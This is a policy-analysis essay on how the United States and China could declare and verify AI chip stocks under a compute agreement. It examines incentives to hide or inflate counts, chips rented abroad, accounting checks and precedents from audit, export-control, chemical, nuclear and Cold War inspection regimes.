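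Classified data centers need separate treatment because the officials who compile a declaration may not have clearance to know about them, and the President would have to approve any release. One option is to publish a single number for all classified chips. The US government already discloses its annual intelligence spending in a similar way, giving the total but not how much each program gets. China would learn roughly how much computing power the national security agencies have, but not where it is or what it is used for.

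Chinese law restricts companies much more than the state. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, requires government bodies to protect state secrets and also "work secrets", a loose category of information that is not formally a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. The Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. China's statistics law bars officials from passing on survey data that identify a respondent.

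None of these laws would be much of an obstacle if the leadership wanted to make a declaration, because the authorities that classify information can also declassify it and approve data transfers. The laws matter more after the declaration, because Beijing can use them to stop company employees from correcting it.

### Why state control makes a declaration less believable

Beijing's control over Huawei, SMIC, the grid companies and customs helps it compile a declaration, but also gives Washington reason to doubt the result. The ministry could order them to report their figures, and it could also tell them what to report. Washington would learn little from matching records, because none of these organizations could safely have contradicted the ministry.

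A false American declaration would need cooperation from organizations that don't all answer to the President. Suppose the US government left out 500,000 of Microsoft's chips. At $30,000 per chip, Microsoft would have $15 billion of hardware in its accounts that was missing from the declaration. An outsider might miss the discrepancy, but auditors and many engineers would have the information to notice it. Some of them might tell a journalist or a member of the opposition in Congress.

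This advantage is smaller than American officials might assume, because the US government can order companies to keep secrets. Chinese officials can cite PRISM, a program through which the National Security Agency collected users' communications from American internet companies from 2007, under orders the companies could not discuss. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. The case suggests that such secrets do come out in the United States, but also that several of the hyperscalers took part in one for years. A six-year delay would be far too long for an agreement that capped training runs.

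Washington also can't discount everything Beijing declares, since some statements would be risky to make if they were false. A declaration that listed each site and its chip count would give the US government thousands of details to compare with satellite images, export licences and intercepted messages, and one clear falsehood would cast doubt on the rest. A single national total carries much less of that risk. More detail would therefore make Beijing's declaration more believable, but it would also reveal more.

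### Reasons to leave chips out

Smuggled chips give China its clearest motive to make an incomplete declaration. ChinaTalk estimates that the country holds about 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a quarter of its estimated total. If Beijing declared them by model and location, it would confirm the smuggling to US prosecutors, who might then trace the chips back to the dealers and close the route.

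Even legal chips could be awkward to declare. Suppose China reported that it had made dies for a million Ascends but had memory for only 300,000. American officials would learn that the controls on memory were working and that loosening them would be a mistake. If China instead reported a million finished chips, they might conclude that the controls were too weak and tighten them. Beijing could reasonably expect new restrictions either way, so it might want limits on new export controls before it declared anything.

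The United States has less reason to hide commercial chips, because everyone knows it has far more of them than China does. Its main worry is military, since a list of classified sites would show foreign intelligence services where to look and, in a war, what to attack. Changes in the number of classified chips could also be revealing. If it doubled in a year, Chinese analysts would infer that a large military or intelligence program had started, even without knowing its purpose.

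A government could limit this exposure by declaring a single total for its classified chips, without details, but the other side couldn't inspect them. If Washington declared 300,000 chips in classified facilities, Beijing couldn't tell whether the true number was 300,000 or two million. Beijing would also want the same exemption for the Chinese military, and it would decide which of its data centers qualified.

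The terms of a limit affect whether a government would be tempted to understate or overstate its chip count. If both sides accepted the same cap on total chips, each would gain by declaring too few, but if they agreed to cut their fleets by 20% from a declared starting point, each would gain by overstating that starting point. A government with 1 million chips that claimed 1.25 million could promise a 20% cut and scrap nothing. Negotiators would have to check for inflated figures as well as undeclared chips.

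Governments may also exaggerate for reasons outside the agreement. Chinese officials want to show that the country can do without Nvidia, and provincial leaders want to attract investment. Those motives could partly offset the temptation to conceal, but they can't be relied on to cancel it out.

### Chips rented abroad

By ChinaTalk's rough estimate, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100 chips outside China. A declaration could assign these chips to the country where they are located, the owner's home country, or the user's home country. The table shows who would declare them if only the United States and China had signed the agreement.

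| Chips | Declared by location | Declared by owner | Declared by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Malaysia, American owner, Chinese user | Nobody | United States | China |
| In Malaysia, Singaporean owner, Chinese user | Nobody | Nobody | China |
| In Malaysia, Chinese owner, Malaysian user | Nobody | China | Nobody |
| In Virginia, American owner, Chinese user | United States | United States | China |

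A rule based on location would leave out every chip in Southeast Asia. A rule based on ownership works better for a cap on total chips, because each chip has one owner at a time and title changes less often than rental contracts do. But it would still miss chips that a Singaporean company rents to a Chinese one. A rule based on use would include them, and it fits a limit on training, where it matters who has the computing power.

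Use is harder to count than ownership because it changes from month to month. A company that rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days and none for the rest of the year uses an average of about 8,000, yet it could complete the 10^26-operation training run in the earlier example during those 90 days. A declaration of rented chips would therefore have to include the peak or total chip-hours as well as the average. It would probably be best for owners to declare their chips and users to declare their rentals, with each rented chip counted once in the total. Where both companies belonged to a party, each list could be checked against the other.

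The US remote-access rule of November 16, 2026, which took effect on publication three days later, gives Washington its own way to find these chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that Chinese companies will have access there to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that share work count as one site, so a million H100-equivalents could stay under the threshold only if spread over more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

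The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data center that served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule was published has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies even to operators that didn't import the hardware, and sites run by American companies are not exempt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers some arrangements in which a data center trains models for Chinese companies.

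Export paperwork would help with a declaration. Before shipping chips, suppliers have to find out whether Chinese companies own or control a foreign data center's customers, and keep records of the answers. Operators that apply for licences will have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers. Computing that only ranks or recommends products and content, as shopping and video apps do, is exempt, but the exporter still has to report it. The chips used for this might be able to train a model later, so a full declaration should include them.

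It is unclear how long these records will last. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to extend its authority to such rentals, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, and a court could agree.

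The rule gives Beijing a new reason not to declare rented chips. BIS says its earlier rules have prohibited some of these rentals since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In BIS's view, the ban covers exports of chips to a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it has urged companies that broke the ban to report themselves. BIS could use a Chinese list of rented clusters to find foreign companies to investigate. China is unlikely to help Washington enforce the rule. Its commerce ministry calls the rule arbitrary interference in "normal trade and cooperation" and has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

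Host countries could supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia could pass totals to the US and China, so that neither would have to rely on the other's declarations. But the disclosures would not necessarily identify the data centers' customers.

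### Checking a declaration by accounting

A government that receives declarations year after year can check whether the numbers add up. The chips a country has at the end of a year should equal the chips it had at the start, plus those it gained and minus those it lost:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

The check requires no visit to a data center, but it is only as precise as the figures that go into it. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, a figure both sides accept as exact, and exports and retires none during the year. Outsiders estimate that it produced 600,000 ± 150,000 chips and imported 200,000 ± 50,000, where each ± is one standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. At the end of the year, the country declares 1,650,000.

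expected stock = 1,000,000 + 600,000 + 200,000 = 1,800,000

gap = 1,800,000 − 1,650,000 = 150,000

The gap might be hidden chips, or the production estimate might be too high. If the two errors are independent, they partly offset each other on average, so analysts combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

combined error = √(150,000² + 50,000²) ≈ 158,000

The gap is smaller than the combined error. If errors follow a bell curve, an honest declaration would fall short by at least this much about one time in six, which is too often for the gap to justify an accusation.

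Suppose the country then hands over factory and customs records, which confirm the central figures but reduce the margins of error to ±10,000 for production and ±20,000 for imports.

combined error = √(10,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 22,000

The same gap of 150,000 chips is now nearly seven times the combined error, so chance no longer plausibly explains it. If the receiving government investigates any gap larger than twice the combined error, a country could hide about 316,000 chips without triggering an investigation when the government relies on outside estimates, but only about 45,000 when it has the records.

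The country under suspicion supplies many of those records and could falsify them. Import records are harder to fake because the exporting country has its own copy. For chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, every production record is inside China. The figure of ± 10,000 holds only if the factory's books are genuine, and a government could erase the gap by forging them. Production of US-designed chips would be easier to check in principle, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and has its own records. But Beijing would have to trust figures from TSMC or Taiwan's customs service.

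A government could also explain the gap by claiming that it had retired 150,000 old chips. The expected stock would then fall to 1,650,000 and match the declaration, even if those chips were running in a secret data center. Retirements and exports would therefore need their own evidence, such as serial numbers and proof of destruction. The parties would also have to run the calculation separately for each type of chip, because a surplus of weaker chips could otherwise offset missing 910Cs.

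Smuggled chips would push the declared total above the expected one. If the country above had 200,000 smuggled chips that nobody had counted as imports, an honest declaration would be 2,000,000, or 200,000 more than expected. With accurate records, that surplus would be about nine times the combined error, so Beijing could not declare its smuggled chips truthfully and hope that Washington would overlook them among the legal ones. A one-time amnesty could solve this by letting each side include all its chips in its opening stock without saying where they came from.

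The opening stock is the hardest number to check. If its error were ±100,000 instead of zero, the combined error would rise to about 102,000 even with good factory and customs records, and the gap of 150,000 would again be inconclusive. If a government hid 200,000 chips before the first declaration and never declared them, its books would still balance every year. The hidden chips would matter less as the declared fleet grew. If that fleet doubled each year from 1 million, they would equal 20% of it at the start and 2.5% after three years. They would therefore matter most in the agreement's first years, when the two governments had the least experience of checking each other.

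## What do earlier inspection and audit arrangements show about unequal openness?

The United States and China already have some experience checking each other. American inspectors read the files of Chinese auditors and visit Chinese buyers of controlled technology. In both cases, China became more cooperative in 2022, after Washington set a penalty for refusal. Both countries also admit international inspectors to private chemical plants and some nuclear sites. Earlier, the Soviet Union eventually accepted American inspectors, although it was far more closed than China is now.

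### The auditors of US-listed Chinese companies

Companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board's staff inspect an audit firm by choosing some of its audits and reading the working papers, which record what the auditors checked. They inspect firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). As of 2021, they had never fully inspected a firm based in mainland China, Mondaq reports.

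China objected on grounds of secrecy. According to The Accountant, Chinese law requires companies to keep records of their domestic transactions in China, and rules on state secrets and national security limit foreigners' access to them. A 2013 memorandum let the PCAOB request documents for investigations but did not enable regular inspections. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed about $300 million of invented sales, and Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act later that year.

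Under the Act, if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was obstructing inspections, the US securities regulator had to ban trading in the companies that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021. In August 2022, up to 264 companies worth about $870 billion faced a possible ban, according to S&P Global. China signed an agreement on August 26, before the second annual finding was due.

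The secrecy rules turned out to be negotiable. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese officials take the lead in any on-site inspection. The agreement then gave the PCAOB the sole right to choose which audits to inspect, access to complete working papers, and direct access to the auditors for interviews and testimony. The Chinese regulator, however, said that the terms bound both sides equally and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Since American companies hardly ever list in China, equal terms placed almost no burden on the United States, but they let Beijing present the deal as reciprocal.

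The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting that it had full access. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They deliberately included the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. They chose five audits at the start and added three later, one after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The PCAOB says it received everything it asked for, without redactions, and in December it withdrew its finding against China.

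The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, according to Thomson Reuters. The PCAOB tends to choose riskier audits, so the deficiency rate for all Chinese audits is probably lower. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

Alibaba's audit was probably among the eight, but nobody has officially confirmed it. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the first batch would include Alibaba, JD.com and Yum China, and that the PCAOB had notified their respective auditors, PwC, Deloitte and KPMG (Euronews, 2022). CFO Dive notes that the board didn't name the companies. The board inspected no Deloitte firm in China that autumn, so the sources were either wrong about JD.com or describing a plan that later changed.

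Two weeks before China signed the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited commercial reasons, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB would be unable to inspect their future audits. Under an AI agreement, a government could similarly avoid inspection by moving its most sensitive computing into facilities that the agreement exempts.

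Inspections continue, though US officials are less satisfied than they were in 2022. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the head of the US securities regulator, told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new leaders (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). They would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made his first visit to China and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The 2022 inspections all took place in Hong Kong, so the PCAOB now also works on the mainland.

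For AI chips, the audit case shows that Beijing can set aside secrecy rules for a foreign inspector when it has reason to. It is less useful as a guide to counting chips, because PCAOB staff check whether auditors did their job and don't visit a company's data centers to count its servers. Auditors also look mainly for overstated assets, because managers usually want their companies to look richer than they are. Ordinary audit tests are therefore less suited to catching a company that hides chips to stay under a cap. KPMG audits Huawei too, but the PCAOB can examine only audits of companies that fall under US securities law, so the agreement gives it no access to Huawei's.

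### Checks on American goods in China

BIS, the US export control agency, visits foreign buyers of controlled American products to check that the goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. In China, the commerce ministry arranges these end-use checks and sends officials along under a 2004 understanding. Former BIS officials say the ministry has long obstructed checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). By October 2022, China had not allowed a check for more than two years.

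That month BIS began penalizing the buyers. Under the new policy, as JD Supra describes it, if BIS can't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, BIS starts to put the buyer on the Unverified List, which makes trade with American suppliers harder. If the host government's refusal still prevents a check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts to move the buyer to the Entity List, which generally requires suppliers to get a licence that BIS may well deny. A company can therefore lose its American suppliers through no fault of its own, as Wilson Sonsini points out. The same day, BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List and removed nine, according to the Federal Register (2022). One of the 31 was YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory.

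Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said he was seeing "better behavior" on December 6, the day the second deadline passed for those 31. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year of the policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). By August 2023, successful checks had allowed BIS to remove another 27 China-based entities from the Unverified List, according to the same publication's *BIS Removes Chinese Companies, Others From Unverified List* (2023).

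The rule may explain only part of the improvement. China had nearly closed its borders during the pandemic, and reopening them in January 2023 would have made visits easier anyway. But Estevez noticed the improvement a month before the reopening, so the threat probably had some effect of its own.

The same policy failed with Russia, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Washington had already imposed sweeping export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine, so Russian companies had little American trade left to protect. Threatening to cut off a company's supplies works only if it still has supplies to lose. Huawei, on the Entity List since 2019, is closer to the Russian companies' position than to YMTC's in 2022.

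A completed check may also prove little. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, doubted that inspectors would leave confident that nobody had doctored the records, Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported. Suppose that 2% of buyers have diverted their goods, and BIS visits 130 buyers chosen at random. If a visit always exposes diversion, the chance of finding at least one case is 93%:

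1 − 0.98¹³⁰ ≈ 0.93

If advance notice and false records let nine out of ten cheats pass, each visit has only a 0.2% chance of exposing anything, and the chance of finding a case falls to 23%:

1 − 0.998¹³⁰ ≈ 0.23

The number of checks that China allows is therefore a poor measure of how much BIS learns from them.

Wasil and colleagues suggest the State Department's Blue Lantern program as a model for tracking AI hardware. Blue Lantern checks the buyers of American arms before the government grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. A similar program could cover Nvidia's licensed sales to China, but it would not give the United States a right to inspect Huawei's Ascend chips.

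### Chemical plants in private hands

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for governments declaring what private companies own. It took effect in 1997, with the United States and China among its first members. It bans chemical weapons but lets industry make ingredients that have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors can visit if the site makes more than 200 tonnes.

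Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to a national authority, which sends the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects these reports. China's national office sits within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the country has received hundreds of inspections. Either government could therefore ask for chip counts through an agency that already collects industrial data for foreign inspectors.

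The convention also lets a host limit what inspectors see, under rules for managed access. During a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at a site in another, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, and it can have inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. At a data center, inspectors could perhaps count chips behind covered screens. They would find it much harder to find out what the chips had been computing without seeing something the owner wanted to protect.

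The United States was slow to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law that let the government collect companies' declarations did not pass until October 1998, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The law also lets the President refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, a right the convention doesn't grant. It bars inspectors from sending chemical samples to laboratories outside the country and allows companies to leave some mixtures with low concentrations of listed chemicals out of their reports. If a company refuses entry, officials need a warrant, and for a challenge inspection they must show probable cause, as in a criminal case.

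These limits matter to the argument from imbalance because the more open country was the one that narrowed the inspections. Congress was protecting trade secrets, constitutional rights and military sites, and data center inspections would raise the same concerns. American negotiators could find it harder to persuade the Senate to accept inspectors than to persuade Beijing. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how other members would react if the United States used the national security exemption to refuse an inspection in a serious dispute.

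Some declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention have also been incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the following decade.

### Unequal duties under nuclear safeguards

The nuclear inspection system shows that states will sometimes accept openly unequal duties. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have no such duty. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States volunteered its civilian plants for inspection. China made a narrower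 offer in the 1980s, covering only facilities it chose to list.

The gap widened with the additional protocols, agreements from the late 1990s onwards that give the IAEA more information and access. The US protocol, in force since 2009, contains all the provisions of the version for countries without nuclear weapons, but lets the government exclude anything of direct national security significance. China's protocol, in force since 2002, requires much less. It mainly commits China to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that don't have nuclear weapons, and it gives inspectors no general right to visit sites in China.

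The United States thus accepted broader duties than China without demanding the same of it. But it gave up little, because it could withhold any sensitive site and neither protocol limits how many weapons either country may have. Accepting unequal inspections would be a much bigger concession under a cap on chips, where each side's willingness to stay below the cap depends on what it knows about the other. The safeguards are a better precedent for voluntary American disclosure meant to bring others into a system than for unequal enforcement of a limit.

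The IAEA's failures are also relevant to chip declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency's original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite regular inspections, and the discovery led governments to strengthen the system through the additional protocols. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, though few states are known to have seriously tried to deceive it.

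Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties with AI agreements would be no worse than ones that nuclear agreements overcame. Data center locations may be sensitive, but so were the locations of nuclear weapon bases, which Washington and Moscow disclosed to each other. The preparation includes finding a way to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them, which nuclear inspectors did not have to do.

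### The Soviet Union, from Open Skies to the INF Treaty

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military facilities and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Open Skies proposal would have given both sides the same duties, but Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers and maps, while the United States knew very little about Soviet ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, called it a plan for spying, and Moscow rejected it.

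Soviet secrecy also hid weakness. In the mid-1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was building far more bombers than it was. U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in 1956, and their photographs helped correct the estimate. China could have a similar reason to keep its chip numbers vague if it has fewer working chips than Washington fears. Spy planes and satellites eventually gave the United States much of what Open Skies would have provided, and in 1972 both sides agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

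Satellites couldn't show whether an underground tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear test. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete test ban, and Washington, which had earlier asked for about 20, wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. In August they settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

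A hypothetical example shows how much four extra inspections would have helped. Suppose seismographs recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year, and inspectors visited sites at random and always recognised a test. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it and seven would have a 35% chance. If five were tests, three inspections would have a 60% chance of finding at least one and seven would have a 92% chance. The extra inspections would have helped most against a series of tests, which a state would need to develop new weapons. Inspections of suspected data centers would work the same way, so a small quota might be enough to deter a state from building a network of 20 hidden sites but not from building just one.

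The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in the 1980s. At a conference in Stockholm in 1986, it agreed that other states could inspect its military exercises up to three times a year and that it could not refuse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, about two-thirds of them Soviet. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years and fewer in each of the next ten. American inspectors were also stationed permanently at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah.

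The United States had earlier asked for far wider access, including inspections of suspected undeclared sites. When the Soviet Union signaled it would agree, American officials reconsidered, partly because Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to sensitive American plants. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites.

INF Treaty inspections were easier than counting chips would be, for two reasons. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one after the deadline would prove a breach, whereas finding one Ascend server would not show that China had exceeded a cap of a million chips. The missiles were also purely military, so inspectors at Votkinsk did not have to avoid seeing customers' data. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, based on its own monitoring, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

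### What came before access

Access in these cases did not depend on general openness. China was no more open to journalists or courts in December 2022 than in December 2021, but the PCAOB went from no access to full access in that time. The Soviet Union had begun to loosen censorship by 1987 but was still a one-party state with secret cities. Since the same imbalance existed when talks failed and when they succeeded, it can't by itself explain the outcomes. Five cases are too few to establish what led to access, but they suggest several conditions that preceded it.

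The inspected government usually had something specific to gain or lose. By allowing inspections, China could keep its companies on American exchanges and its manufacturers supplied. The Soviet Union got the United States to remove Pershing II missiles from West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory in minutes. In 1955, by contrast, Eisenhower offered Moscow mainly information that it could already get.

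Another condition was that the inspections had a narrow purpose. The PCAOB wanted auditors' working papers, and American inspectors at Votkinsk checked whether a banned missile was leaving the factory. Negotiators made less progress when inspectors might roam, as in the 1963 dispute over underground nuclear tests, and even the United States backed away from inspections at undeclared sites.

Stronger arrangements also tended to follow weaker ones. Baker finds this for all the strongest nuclear systems, and the Stockholm inspections preceded those of the INF Treaty. The scandals over Luckin's false accounts and Iraq's weapons program hastened the change. An AI incident that alarmed both governments might have a similar effect, but it would build support for chip inspections in particular only if it exposed a failure of monitoring.

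### Why the delisting threat may not work for chips

The audit agreement is the most encouraging recent case for American negotiators because it is bilateral, involves China, and has lasted four years. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB in 2022, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB), and Washington has no equally strong threat to make over chips.

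With the delisting law, Congress threatened to take away US stock listings that Chinese companies had and wanted to keep. The United States already withholds its best AI chips from China, so it would have to offer access to them instead. But every chip it supplied in return for inspections would add to the fleet the agreement was meant to limit. Beijing may not want the chips either. In January 2026 Chinese authorities told customs agents that Nvidia's H200 was not allowed into the country, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in Shanghai amid China regulatory headwinds*. It was unclear then whether this was a ban, a pause or a bargaining tactic.

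The companies' interests differ too. Hundreds of Chinese companies stood to lose from delisting, which gave Beijing a domestic reason to settle. Huawei has no American listing to lose, and it sells more Ascend chips when Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's. Alibaba has an American listing, but its shares also trade in Hong Kong, so a trading ban would hurt it less than a company listed only in New York.

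The delisting threat is weakening as fewer Chinese companies list in New York. United Daily News' *陸企赴美上市 降到冰點* (2026) counts only three companies from mainland China and Hong Kong that had completed listings on the main US exchanges so far in 2026, a 20-year low, and attributes this to tighter approvals in China and higher entry requirements at the exchanges. Companies that are already listed would still lose a lot if they were delisted, so the PCAOB's access may well survive, but Congress would find it harder to use the same threat to obtain chip records.

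China also has more leverage than it used in the audit dispute. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers depend on. Within weeks, under a truce, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. If the United States threatened sanctions to get inspectors into Chinese data centers, China could respond with export controls again.

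The PCAOB gained access to Chinese records without having to open American ones in practice. An AI agreement would give Chinese inspectors access to Google's or Microsoft's data centers, or at least to detailed records from them. American companies did not have to accept anything like that in the audit or export cases. They did in the chemical weapons case, but Congress wrote exemptions.

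## Does unequal transparency block a reciprocal agreement?

Closed states have sometimes let inspectors in, so unequal openness doesn't always prevent an agreement. Whether it would prevent one on AI chips depends on how much each government needs to see and how much it can safely show.

### Two requirements for a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why rivals keep paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both better off. It argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state that is complying could prove it by letting the other side inspect.

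States often refuse inspections, they argue, because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to expose cheating well enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Exploiting it could mean war, an arms build-up or sanctions, which would include tighter US controls on chip exports. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

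Their model turns the first requirement into a formula. In simpler notation, and ignoring the discount on future benefits, a state will comply if:

(p + d(1 − p)) × L ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitoring exposes it, L is what the cheater loses if the deal collapses, G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the benefits of the deal if the effort fails and monitoring exposes it, or if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon is then assumed to become known.

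Suppose an effort has a 10% chance of success, a cost of 1 and a possible gain of 100, and the deal is worth 20 to the potential cheater. Monitoring then needs at least a 39% chance of exposing the effort:

(0.1 + 0.9d) × 20 ≥ 0.1 × 100 − 1, so d ≥ 0.39

If the effort is twice as likely to succeed, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state that can build quickly needs much closer monitoring. The assumption that success becomes known fits AI poorly, since a company could train a model and keep it secret. Only monitoring would then expose the breach, and the required chance of detection in the first case would rise from 39% to 45%.

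If the inspected state decides that any monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal too much else, a deal is still possible in the first case but not with the faster effort. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results when they extend the model to let both states arm. They also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

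### An open party and a closed one

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. One has a free press, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Rivals need more inspections in the second state because they can see less from outside. But that state can tolerate less monitoring, because inspections would reveal more about it. Outsiders know less about it to begin with, and its sites contain more secrets.

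The best theoretical support for the claim that unequal openness hinders a deal comes from Coe and Vaynman, who expect two open adversaries to reach agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed state. They offer this as a prediction for others to test. Under their prediction, a closed state makes agreement less likely but still possible.

China only partly resembles their closed state. Its government controls the press, but commercial companies run many of its large AI data centers, and the military doesn't own Alibaba's cloud. The United States doesn't fully match their open state either. Its AI companies probably have more technical secrets to lose than their Chinese rivals, and some of its chips are in classified facilities.

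Open countries have also refused inspections. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed including them in a general disarmament agreement because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The navy's leadership warned in 1932 that some stocks had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

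Refusing an inspection can also mislead the other side. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of a security agency. That agency had hidden the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China turned inspectors away from a data center, the United States would have reason to be suspicious, but it couldn't conclude that the building held undeclared chips.

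### Civilian and military uses of the same chips

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states manage to limit some technologies but not others. They rate 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

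Arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike, a combination they call the "dead zone". They put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this category. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other American systems.

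Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. To tell whether a system was military, an inspector might have to examine its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They suggest that states agree on how to behave instead of what they may own, even though states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced is closer to this kind of agreement than a chip cap would be.

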